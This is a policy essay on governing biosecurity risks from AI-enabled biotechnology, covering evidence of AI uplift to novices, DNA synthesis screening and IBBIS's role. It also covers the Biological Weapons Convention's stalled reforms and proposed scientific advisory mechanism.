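# Is a new international body needed to govern biosecurity risks from AI-enabled biotechnology?

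## What has to be governed, and who governs it now?

Biosecurity means keeping dangerous organisms and toxins away from people who would misuse them, and preventing their accidental release. The main international instrument is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, a treaty that binds states. Since the 2000s, a second, looser layer of governance has developed around the companies that sell synthetic DNA, some of which check their customers and what they order. AI-enabled biotechnology, meaning research and engineering in which AI systems design molecules or genomes or guide laboratory work, creates problems for both layers. It may let more people do dangerous work, and it can produce genetic sequences unlike any on existing lists of dangerous ones. Nearly all of it is dual use, meaning that a model that helps a vaccine team can also help someone who wants to cause harm.

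The companies, customers and software are in dozens of countries, so some experts want a new international body. Whether one makes sense depends on what needs governing and how much of it existing institutions already cover.

### What AI changes

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that offer expert help with explaining, planning and troubleshooting. Biological design tools are models trained on biological data to predict or generate proteins, genes or genomes. Chatbots are a worry mostly because they could bring a novice closer to the level of a trained biologist, and design tools because they could help a trained biologist make something that has never existed in nature. The two are starting to merge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers are adding chat interfaces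 to design software, and general AI agents can now operate specialised tools. How much this helps an inexpert user is unclear, because few people have studied it.

Evidence on chatbots from written tests conflicts with evidence from laboratories. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set open-ended biology questions on which people with PhDs scored about 38 percent. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best models beat that score by up to 60 percent and beat experts at troubleshooting experiments by up to 90 percent. Non-experts with a chatbot had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recreating a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds are not probabilities, so this does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed.) The same models still failed at some multi-step design work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab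 work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a chatbot's help, but that claim is hard for outsiders to assess because it rests on internal studies.

Computer-based exercises show a similar gain. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The advantage disappeared on one long virology exercise, for which novices with and without chatbots received the key scientific paper. The researchers suspect this was because novices only had to read the paper, not search for the information. If so, much of the benefit of chatbots to novices comes from finding the right information quickly.

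The most demanding public test was a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading chatbots with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that model making a virus from a known sequence, using a benign virus as a stand-in. Four people in the chatbot group completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), against five in the internet group (6.6 percent). With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and there are hints of one. Chatbot users were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a pooled estimate suggests they were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range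 from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the trial participants' transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, so the trial may not show that hands-on skill, which biologists call tacit knowledge, keeps novices out. Models from 2026 did better on the same sort of question. The trial is therefore good evidence about the chatbots of mid-2025 but offers little reassurance about those on sale in December 2026. Developers have meanwhile shifted their tests from whether models give good advice towards whether they can do the work themselves. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's model had to carry out simulated laboratory work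 on harmless organisms by itself.

There is little evidence of actual misuse. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it had blocked activity that could have supported biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). The company flagged five cases over about nine months and did not claim that the users meant harm, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The head of MI5, Britain's security service, said in October that the outcome he feared had not yet happened.

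The clearest result for biological design tools is a set of 16 new viral genomes that researchers generated with AI. They described the work in *Science* in August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* (2026). The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and doctors may one day use them against resistant infections. Designing a dangerous human virus is a different and harder task, and AI-generated designs often fail when tested. Still, the work showed that a model can generate a whole working genome, where earlier tools had produced single proteins.

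Access to these tools is loosely controlled. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. Another study it cites rated 23 percent of the top-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and well over half of those were fully open source. If AI agents can rebuild a withheld tool from its published description, withholding it will only delay access. In October 2026, AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* introduced a test of whether they can.

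### Why DNA synthesis is a control point

A designed genome is a text file that can't hurt anyone until someone turns it into physical DNA or RNA. Most laboratories buy that material from a provider, a company that makes or sells it. For *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that favours mandatory screening, compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen needs synthetic DNA. An order for it also reveals a good deal about the buyer's purpose, while an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing. Long, accurate stretches of DNA are hard to make, so only about 200 companies sell them, roughly 70 percent of them in China, the United States and the European Union.

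Synthesis screening means checking an order before making or shipping it. There are two kinds of check, and each catches some problems the other misses. In sequence screening, software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags any sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA that could contribute to a pathogen's or toxin's harmfulness. A flag normally leads to human review rather than automatic refusal, because many legitimate laboratories study dangerous organisms. In customer screening, the provider checks that the buyer exists, belongs to a credible institution and has a plausible reason for the order.

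AI weakens sequence screening in particular, because the software looks for resemblance to known harmful sequences. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that protein design tools can produce variants of harmful proteins that existing software has more trouble detecting, and that software updates substantially reduced this weakness. Someone has to find such weaknesses, warn the vendors and keep the details from spreading. Benchtop synthesizers make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside company reviews the order, and it is screened only if the machine has a built-in check.

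### Who screens, and why many do not

The most quoted figure on coverage comes from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss foundation that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, launched in 2024. IBBIS maintains a world map of DNA suppliers. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report from it that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. (Peresson works at IBBIS.)

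The 90 percent figure doesn't measure how much of the world's synthetic DNA ships unchecked. A company may screen without saying so publicly, and the figure counts firms rather than orders, so a large manufacturer weighs the same as a small reseller. The total also includes third-party vendors and makers of benchtop machines across 81 countries, according to IBBIS's description of the map, which Longterm Wiki archived in March 2026. According to the same description, over 500 of these companies need to screen if they want to be sure of complying with local rules such as export controls. The gap between that number and the 69 suggests that many companies are either screening without saying so or quietly failing to comply, but the map doesn't contain the information needed to determine which.

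The figure also doesn't measure how well providers screen. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation ordered DNA from 38 providers. Thirty-six of them shipped material that would have been enough to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. These included 12 of the 13 tested members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members pledge to follow a shared screening protocol, so even firms that say they screen, and do, can miss a dangerous order.

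Economic incentives explain much of the gap. A provider that screens pays for software and staff, and sometimes delays or loses a sale. A rival that skips the checks can sell faster and cheaper, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer market. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Screening costs are modest. In one study that IFP cites, a human reviewer cost about $14 per customer, and AI assistance cut that to $1.18. But the private return is close to zero. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and without good records nobody could easily trace misused DNA to its maker. Responsible providers have asked governments to impose the same duty on everyone. So far national rules are patchy. NTI pointed out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the US policy reaches only federally funded science.

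Researchers disagree about how much the hold-outs matter, and the answer directly affects the case for a global body. Zakaria and colleagues hold that the least strict providers set the level of risk, which supports rules that apply everywhere. In IFP's modelling, however, screening achieves little when fewer than half of providers do it but deters or catches a substantial share of attackers at 70 to 80 percent coverage. Mandates in a handful of jurisdictions could achieve that coverage. The result assumes that attackers cannot tell which companies screen. A public map of screening practices is useful to campaigners, but it makes that assumption less realistic.

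### The treaty and its missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force in 1975 and has more than 185 member states. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or help anyone else do so. They must also prevent these activities on their own territory. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covers the use of biological weapons in war. The BWC's ban depends on purpose rather than on a list of organisms, so it applies to a pathogen designed by an AI system just as it does to anthrax.

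It is hard to tell from outside whether biological work is meant for weapons. Vaccine plants and weapons plants can use much the same equipment, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after it joined the BWC. The treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. The treaty's only permanent staff are a support unit in Geneva, which organises meetings and collects the declarations that members make, in practice voluntarily, about their laboratories. States gave the unit three posts in 2006 and agreed to add a fourth in 2022, whereas the agency that polices the ban on chemical weapons employs several hundred people.

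Governments tried to close the gap from 1995, when they began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities, accept visits and submit to investigations, under a new international organisation. The chairman had produced a full compromise text by the spring of 2001, but the United States rejected it that July, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and trade secrets. Several other governments also had reservations, but the American refusal ended the negotiation because agreement required consensus. The objection still applies, since AI does not make a laboratory's intentions easier to inspect. Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they created a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty.

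Even with inspectors, the BWC would do little to regulate the DNA trade. As Kato and colleagues point out, the treaty contains no operational rules on screening, providers' duties or benchtop machines, and no other binding global standard covers these areas.

### What a new body could be, and what it would do

People who call for "a new body" can mean very different things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others. Some mean a non-governmental standards body, such as IBBIS, which can start work quickly and deal with companies directly but cannot compel anyone. Others mean a new organ inside an existing treaty, such as the standing arrangement for scientific advice now under discussion in the BWC, which would have the member states' authority but also need their agreement. The most ambitious proposal is a new intergovernmental agency with legal powers, like the one governments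 failed to create in 2001.

The work itself divides into six tasks:

1. Scientific assessment: following what AI systems and laboratories can do, and telling governments which changes matter.
2. Standard setting: agreeing which sequences deserve concern, which customers need closer checks and what a provider must do after a flag.
3. Testing of screening tools: measuring whether software and companies catch the orders they should, including sequences that AI has redesigned.
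4. Custody of hazardous data: holding material such as test sequences and reports of weaknesses, which defenders need and attackers could exploit, and deciding who may see it.
5. Enforcement against companies: auditing providers and makers of benchtop synthesizers, and penalising those that ignore the rules. This takes legal power over firms, which today belongs to national governments.
6. Verification of states: establishing whether a government is keeping its promise not to build biological weapons. This takes access to a country's facilities, which only that country can grant.

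## What could a new international body do, and what has IBBIS done so far?

NTI, the US non-profit behind IBBIS, began arguing for a new body before AI was its main worry. In 2018 researchers reported making horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought from a commercial provider. NTI's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* (2020), a joint report with the World Economic Forum, cited this as a sign that people could make other viruses the same way. Screening was also taking a growing share of providers' costs, which put pressure on companies to do less of it. The report's expert group wanted a shared screening system that newcomers to the market could afford, and an international organisation to run it and promote its use.

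That organisation became IBBIS. NTI's case for it rests largely on weak national oversight. NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science (IBBIS)* reports that 94 percent of countries have no national oversight measures for dual-use research, a figure from the Global Health Security Index, a country ranking that NTI helps produce. That gap could also justify helping governments write better laws. The document presents IBBIS as a complement to the World Health Organization and the UN's disarmament office, but doesn't explain why an organ of the BWC couldn't do the work.

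*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024), written partly by NTI and IBBIS staff, points out that the US government paid for much of the early screening software. The funding was closely tied to defence and intelligence agencies, and export controls limited who could use the software, so foreign companies had little reason to trust it. Zakaria and colleagues add that IBBIS's screening software is based in Switzerland so that it won't look like any one country's system. These are good reasons to avoid dependence on a single government, but a treaty organ would avoid that too. The stronger argument against a treaty organ is the practical one that BWC members decide by consensus and the treaty gives them no direct dealings with companies.

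NTI added AI to its case for a new international body when *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023) recommended an international forum on AI and biology. NTI held the first meeting of what is now the AIxBio Global Forum in April 2024. The more than 25 participants included staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India and Nigeria. They noted that no global platform existed for coordinating work on the risks of AI-enabled biotechnology. According to NTI's *AI Bio Global Forum Structure and Goals White Paper* (2024), the forum's job is to guide research on reducing risk and to spread good practice. It is a place for scientific assessment and advice, and governments don't have to follow its recommendations.

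NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes that developers sort their tools by risk and limit the riskier ones to users who can show a legitimate purpose.

### How NTI set up IBBIS

NTI launched IBBIS on 15 February 2024, on the margins of the Munich Security Conference (NTI, 2024). Its first executive director was Piers Millett, a trained microbiologist who, according to NTI, had worked for the BWC for over a decade and served as deputy head of its support unit. The 13 members of its advisory group came from 12 countries, including China, India, Pakistan and Zambia. Philanthropic donors covered the initial costs. NTI expected IBBIS to move beyond DNA screening within three years, perhaps by helping research funders and journals review risky work.

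According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, IBBIS was registered as an independent Swiss foundation in June 2024, received a $3 million launch grant from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, and has about ten staff. That is a small staff for an organisation with a worldwide remit, though more than twice the size of the BWC's support unit.

### What happens to an order

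IBBIS's main product is the Common Mechanism, also called commec, a free program that providers run on their own computers. This lets them keep the promise they usually make to customers not to share sequences with third parties. Wheeler and colleagues describe a design in which an order can go through three checks.

The program first compares the order with a "biorisk" database of sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. It uses statistical profiles instead of exact matches, so it can also recognise variants, including engineered ones. It then searches public databases for the organism that the order most resembles, and checks whether that organism is on international control lists. This second step catches material from a dangerous virus even if nobody knows what that stretch of the sequence does.

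The last check is meant to prevent false alarms. Many genes in dangerous bacteria do ordinary work, such as keeping the cell alive, and flagging all of them would overwhelm the reviewers. When the closest match is a listed organism other than a virus, the program looks for genes with a known harmless function and lets them through.

That leaves a small group of sequences of unknown function from listed organisms. Wheeler and colleagues let each provider decide how to handle these, so two companies with the same software may treat the same order differently. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of IBBIS's own tests, commec wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of real synthetic biology designs and performed about as well as commercial products.

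When an order is flagged, the DNA provider has to decide whether to trust the customer. IBBIS has written forms and step-by-step guidance for this, which *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) explains. Every new customer gives a name, contact details, an institution and a delivery address, and the provider checks them against watchlists and maps. A customer who orders a sequence of concern must also give stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or official ID, show evidence of relevant work, and describe what they want the DNA for. If a biosafety officer at the customer's institution signs off on the project, the provider does not have to judge the science. The provider must still get any export licence it needs before shipping.

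In practice this is laborious. Customers often write only "research purposes", and a reviewer who is expert in one pathogen may know little about the next. An early draft of the form asked every established institution for formal biosafety approval. IBBIS then learned that some highly reputable laboratories, including some with funding from the Institut Pasteur, have no such process, so it added other ways to qualify. Providers also reported that scientists in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, including those at well-known universities, commonly use personal email accounts, which a reviewer in Boston could easily mistake for a warning sign. An international body can collect this kind of knowledge well without any legal power.

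### From guidance to enforceable standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published ISO 20688-2 in 2024. Zakaria and colleagues call it the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening DNA orders. It is not binding on any country. Carter and colleagues compared its customer checks with American and British guidance and with the protocol of the IGSC, the industry group. All four call for identity checks on every customer and for evidence of legitimate use when an order contains a sequence of concern. The ISO standard is less detailed and does not mention government permits or export-control declarations.

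A provider that follows all of this still needs to know which sequences should trigger the extra checks, and experts have never fully agreed on that. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, whose participants include screening-software developers and large DNA companies, is trying to reach as much agreement as it can. The commentary *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) summarises the reasoning that Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, a US defence research company, and Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS set out in a 2025 paper with the same title. Without an agreed standard, a cautious provider loses customers who think its checks are excessive, while a permissive one risks penalties if officials take a stricter view, so even a responsible company has a reason to oppose strong enforcement.

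Beal and Alexanian propose enforcing the parts that experts already agree on. The consortium sorts sequences into those that should be flagged, those that should not, and those still in dispute or doubt. In an IGSC analysis of test sequences, experts agreed about roughly 76 percent and disagreed about 5 percent, while the rest were too poorly studied to classify. By September 2025 the consortium had released standards for viruses with pandemic potential and for regulated toxins. Voluntary third-party testing became available a month later.

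The two want industry to lead because governments lack the staff to assess the risk of each sequence, and because strict early rules in one country could send buyers to suppliers in another. An obvious drawback is that companies have an interest in standards they can easily meet. Starting from agreed cases also postpones dealing with the unfamiliar sequences that AI tools are good at producing. The plan's roadmap for the United States begins with proof that a provider has a working screening system and moves on to tests of how well it works, but the later stages need governments to set rules and enforce them against companies that refuse to comply.

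IBBIS leads the DNA Screening Standards Consortium, which is meant to make standards consistent across borders, according to *Closing the implementation gap*, a 2026 paper on screening in the EU. Longterm Wiki dates the consortium's launch to November 2025. If it succeeds, a provider that sells in several countries could follow one set of checks, and buyers would find fewer weak spots to exploit. Zakaria and colleagues describe participation in both consortia as voluntary and uneven.

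### Who should hold dangerous data?

Research on protein design provides the most convincing example of work for a neutral body. In late 2023, a team led by Microsoft began a confidential project to test whether AI could redesign harmful proteins to evade screening software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, reports that open-source tools produced variants that the software of the time could not reliably detect. The team worked with software developers on a fix before publishing, as security researchers do with flaws in operating systems. After the fix, the programs caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

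These were computer predictions, and a redesigned protein may not work at all. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the laboratory with harmless proteins. The design tools it covered could not reliably redesign a protein so that it still worked and evaded detection. That is reassuring about the tools of 2025, but NTI's spring 2026 review of the field found that protein design was still improving.

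Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then gave four repaired programs a harder test. Two did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, though alternative versions of both did better. The researchers concluded that repaired software works against widely used design tools but would fail against future tools that could make working proteins with very little resemblance to natural ones. Defenders would then need software that predicts what a sequence does, which nobody has ready for use. The published results identify the programs only by number, so a provider can't use them to choose a product. A trusted testing body could confidentially tell providers how the products compare.

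The *Science* team sorted its data and code by hazard and gave IBBIS control over access, because the data would help other defenders but might also help an attacker. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and an expert committee reviews each request. Approved applicants sign agreements that include confidentiality terms. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes provisions for releasing material once the risk has passed, and for transferring it to another organisation if IBBIS can no longer do the job. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme permanently. IBBIS also handles requests for the sensitive data from the 2026 study.

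Microsoft would have been an awkward gatekeeper because some applicants may work for its competitors. A government might have favoured its own researchers. IBBIS is less open to either suspicion, although it isn't completely detached, because Alexanian co-wrote both screening studies and commec is one of the programs a provider might choose. The arrangement also relies on private agreements, so IBBIS can refuse to deal with someone who leaks data but has no police powers to investigate them.

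### How far can a voluntary body go?

IBBIS can't make providers screen orders, and its own map shows publicly identifiable screening at only about a tenth of known providers. A fairer test of its work would be how many companies changed their practice because of IBBIS, which the map does not measure. But there is other evidence that good free software is not enough. Besides commec, providers can use SecureDNA, which grew out of an MIT Media Lab project and compares orders with its database in encrypted form. It was still free in April 2026, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

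Zakaria and colleagues report on interviews that IBBIS carried out in 15 African countries. Researchers there said their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few African countries have clear rules. In a country without them, a provider that screens gets no official recognition and has no clear way to report a suspicious order. Free software doesn't solve either problem or reduce the other costs of screening.

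People at IBBIS accept much of this. Wheeler and colleagues write that screening needs further incentives. They suggest the BWC could endorse or even require screening, as could UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep non-state groups from getting weapons of mass destruction. In the meantime, IBBIS could give a seal of approval to providers that meet a basic standard, and this might grow into a certification system. Zakaria and colleagues favour starting with simple checks and tightening them over time, since advanced requirements at the outset could drive smaller providers away. This is a sensible way to prepare for regulation in countries that plan it, but elsewhere it depends on goodwill, which the free-rider problem undermines.

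Legitimacy is a separate difficulty, because a US non-profit founded IBBIS with private money, and IBBIS's guidance can affect which scientists get the DNA they order. IBBIS has responded by working openly. It publishes commec's code and the initial databases, and experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped design the program. The baseline version flags only material from pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate, so IBBIS does not have to make the most contested judgments.

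That choice limits coverage. Wheeler and colleagues concede that the baseline captures only a fraction of the sequences someone could misuse, and that widening it would require either new international agreement or optional additions. Publishing the code also lets attackers study it. The developers reply that the program recognises many variants of known threats and that outside review will improve it, as it has with open-source security software. I expect this to hold more for ordinary threats than for novel AI designs, because defenders have fewer known examples of those designs to learn from.

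Funding is also a concern, because donors can change their priorities and the Microsoft endowment supports only the data programme. A body that sets industry standards could charge companies fees, but it would then depend on the companies it is supposed to hold to account.

### Would a stronger agency do better?

An intergovernmental agency could have a mandate and regular contributions from its member states. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed one at the UN General Assembly in September 2020. His International Agency for Biological Safety would build on the BWC and answer to the UN Security Council. Kazakhstan's own history with biological weapons includes a huge anthrax plant that the Soviet Union built at Stepnogorsk. Kazakh diplomats have promoted the idea since, but governments have not created the agency.

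Answering to the Security Council would give the agency authority but also expose its work to vetoes. Any plan for inspections would meet the same objections as in 2001. The agency would also need the backing of national laws to penalise a DNA company.

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a US think tank, James Lewis (2026) doubts that governments would get as far as these questions. He argues that Cold War arms agreements grew out of a fear shared by Soviet and American leaders, who remembered the Second World War and had learned from the Cuban Missile Crisis how close they were to nuclear war. He sees no such common view of AI today. China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear. Lewis would keep any talks small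 and start them outside the UN. He opposes letting private-sector leaders take part as the equals of states, because that risks turning "negotiations into seminars".

Lewis also thinks that AI changes less than people fear, because biological weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, however cleverly someone designs them. This argument is more persuasive about governments than about terrorists who don't mind dying. His claim that nobody has used such weapons, apart from two small attacks, is wrong. Japan used them against Chinese cities in the Second World War, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States.

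NTI wants to make progress without waiting for a treaty. In a statement developed with the AIxBio Global Forum, NTI (2025) calls on governments, companies, academics, philanthropists and civil society to build safeguards together, which is close to the format Lewis warns against. On technical matters, the record so far supports NTI's approach. Standards bodies agreed on ISO 20688-2 when relations between the great powers were already poor, and software developers fixed a shared weakness within months. But nobody had to accept inspections or penalties in either case, so these successes provide little evidence about whether an agency with real powers is achievable.

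Lewis considers any AI agreement without China to be of limited value. The same applies to voluntary standards, because China is one of the main centres of DNA manufacturing. IBBIS has had a Chinese adviser from the start, and the IGSC has members headquartered in China, but neither link commits the Chinese government to anything.

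## Can the Biological Weapons Convention or the World Health Organization do the work?

Unlike voluntary standards, the BWC binds China, Russia, the United States and 186 other countries. Only eight countries are not parties to it, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). A new agency would have to recruit its own members, so reformers would rather give the BWC better advice and more staff. But any member can block a change, and nearly four years of talks had produced no final agreement when the last round opened on 7 December 2026.

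### The case for reform

The Biological Weapons Convention's ban already covers newly designed pathogens, so AI gives governments no reason to rewrite it. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), arms control analyst Richard Guthrie credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. Its contribution is hard to measure because governments had other reasons to avoid these weapons, including the danger to their own side. Still, a new agency would need a ban like this one to enforce.

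A second forum would also compete for the same few specialists. In August 2026 the Working Group split into small parallel groups to save time, and some smaller delegations told Guthrie that they couldn't follow everything. Several had only one person available for most of the week. Even Australia asked for more time on one passage because its diplomats couldn't attend every group, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. If delegations also had to staff a separate body for AI and biology, poorer countries would probably be the first to stop attending.

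The threat is also broader than AI. Khotcholava (2026), writing for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must also cover attacks on agriculture and equipment. By that reasoning, a body devoted to AI would be too narrow.

Many BWC members also have few scientists of their own to consult. The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific organisations worldwide, points out that the BWC has relied on occasional expert panels and papers submitted by national delegations. It wants a dedicated source of advice for every member, whatever its scientific resources. A group like IBBIS can publish good technical guidance, but it has no formal role in the treaty's decisions.

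### Can the treaty move fast enough?

The 2022 conference that created the Working Group gave it 60 days of substantive meetings over four years. The conference hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. The group's recommendations go to the Review Conference in 2027, and unless that conference puts them into effect at once, some could be delayed until the next one in 2032. The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, warned of this risk in August 2026.

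Meyer opened that session by pointing to reports of AI-designed viruses and warning of a gap between what the technology can do and what governments understand. He then asked delegates to confirm passages they had already accepted in informal talks. Someone objected to the first passage, and several more objections followed. Guthrie writes in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that he considered headlining his last report on the February session "arguing over phrasing while biothreats develop". He decided this was too pessimistic but thought it contained some truth.

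Turnover among diplomats slows the talks. Before 2022, several organisations had taught diplomats how governments use scientific advice. Guthrie thought that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of the delegates had been through that training. The treaty also has little money. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020) that its budget was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The Working Group's October 2025 draft would raise the permanent staff from four to seven, but in February 2026 delegates left the number blank.

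The draft's recommendations on science and national laws mention neither AI nor DNA synthesis. Some delegates avoided naming technologies because a general text stays relevant longer. That makes sense for a treaty meant to last, but a DNA provider needs to know which orders to stop. Even if states agreed on this text quickly, the BWC would still have no screening standard.

Lewis proposes starting with small-group talks outside the UN, which would not have to satisfy 189 governments. Some delegates have also privately wondered about using another forum. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as an obvious choice. Its members could use it to organise scientific advice and investigations of alleged attacks, without the argument over aid and trade that has held up the BWC talks. But the Protocol applies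 only once somebody uses a weapon, so it would do little to stop someone from designing a virus and ordering its DNA.

### How the science and technology mechanism would work

The main reform relevant to AI is a standing arrangement for scientific advice. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC* (Revill, 2023) compared a small expert panel, a body open to every member, and a hybrid of the two. Most delegates now favour the hybrid. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) contains a full design, parts of which delegates have since amended.

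The Review Conference, which meets every five years, would start the process by setting broad themes. The annual meeting of member states could then assign specific questions within them. Governments and the experts themselves could propose topics. A government might ask whether AI tools are making it easier to build a virus from its published sequence.

The question would go first to the Review Group. Every member state could nominate one expert with relevant scientific or technical knowledge. The group would meet for four days a year and write a broad review that records any minority views.

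The Reporting Committee would then study the same question in more depth and write findings and recommendations. Delegates agreed in February 2026 that it should have up to 25 members. Under the 2025 draft, governments would nominate candidates from universities, companies and military organisations, among others, and the Review Conference would appoint them. The committee would meet twice a year for three days each time.

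Its members would serve as independent experts, not as representatives of governments. They would have to declare conflicts of interest, but as of August 2026 delegates had not settled what should happen to a member who hides one. Guthrie, who has sat on advisory committees, notes that experts take such declarations seriously because a false one could ruin their reputation. That gives less assurance about an expert whose career depends on the government that nominated them.

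The mechanism could set up a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outsiders, to study a subject that needs special expertise. Under the 2025 draft, the chair would circulate a proposal, and the group would go ahead unless a state objected by a deadline. This would be the quickest way to study a new AI tool, but any government could block the study.

Delegates argued for months about who should receive the results. Some wanted only the Review Conference to consider them, which could have delayed an urgent warning by years. In August 2026 they agreed that the Review Group would report to member states every year and that the Review Conference would get a five-year compilation, but no government would have to act on the advice.

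Even on an annual schedule, governments that assign a question in December would normally get an answer the following December, which is slow for AI. By the time researchers published the laboratory trial of mid-2025 chatbots, newer models were already giving better advice. The mechanism would be more useful for questions about slower-moving developments, such as whether progress in protein design means screening software needs a different approach. It could also give governments a shared account of the evidence, which Lewis thinks they lack. But it would not set screening standards, test software or hold hazardous data.

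### Why scientific advice depends on a deal about trade

Article X of the BWC commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. For many developing countries, this was part of the bargain for giving up biological weapons. The Working Group is therefore negotiating a second mechanism, for cooperation and assistance, and neither mechanism is likely to pass without the other. A committee of 20 states would recommend projects, such as laboratory training, and a voluntary fund would pay for them.

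The hardest argument concerns sanctions and export controls. Some governments hold that sanctions and refused export licences for peaceful goods violate Article X. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse a sale that might help a weapons programme. According to the United Nations transcript, India, which helped lead the search for a compromise in August 2026, placed the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. Delegates then disagreed about whether a group of all member states "may", "should" or "will" report on cooperation. The United States and Germany wanted "may", Iran wanted "will", and delegates left the choice open.

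This dispute could easily spread to DNA screening. If a provider turns down a laboratory in a country under sanctions, the laboratory's government may see a breach of Article X in what the provider considers a sensible precaution. Importing countries would probably not accept a screening rule under the BWC unless it included a fair way to challenge refusals.

Funding is another obstacle. In August the United States opposed letting the cooperation fund accept contributions from donors that are not BWC members, such as the European Union. Every other country that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the fund couldn't take EU money.

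Delegates also disagree about how far the new bodies should need consensus. Supporters see consensus as the foundation of cooperation between states, while critics point out that it gives every country a veto. The veto is less of a problem for scientific reports, which can record disagreement, than for decisions about what to study. Some governments also insist that only a Review Conference, not an annual meeting, can take decisions, in which case a deadlock there could stall the new bodies for five years. But there is a precedent for more flexibility, because when the 2016 Review Conference failed to agree on a work programme, it passed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which succeeded.

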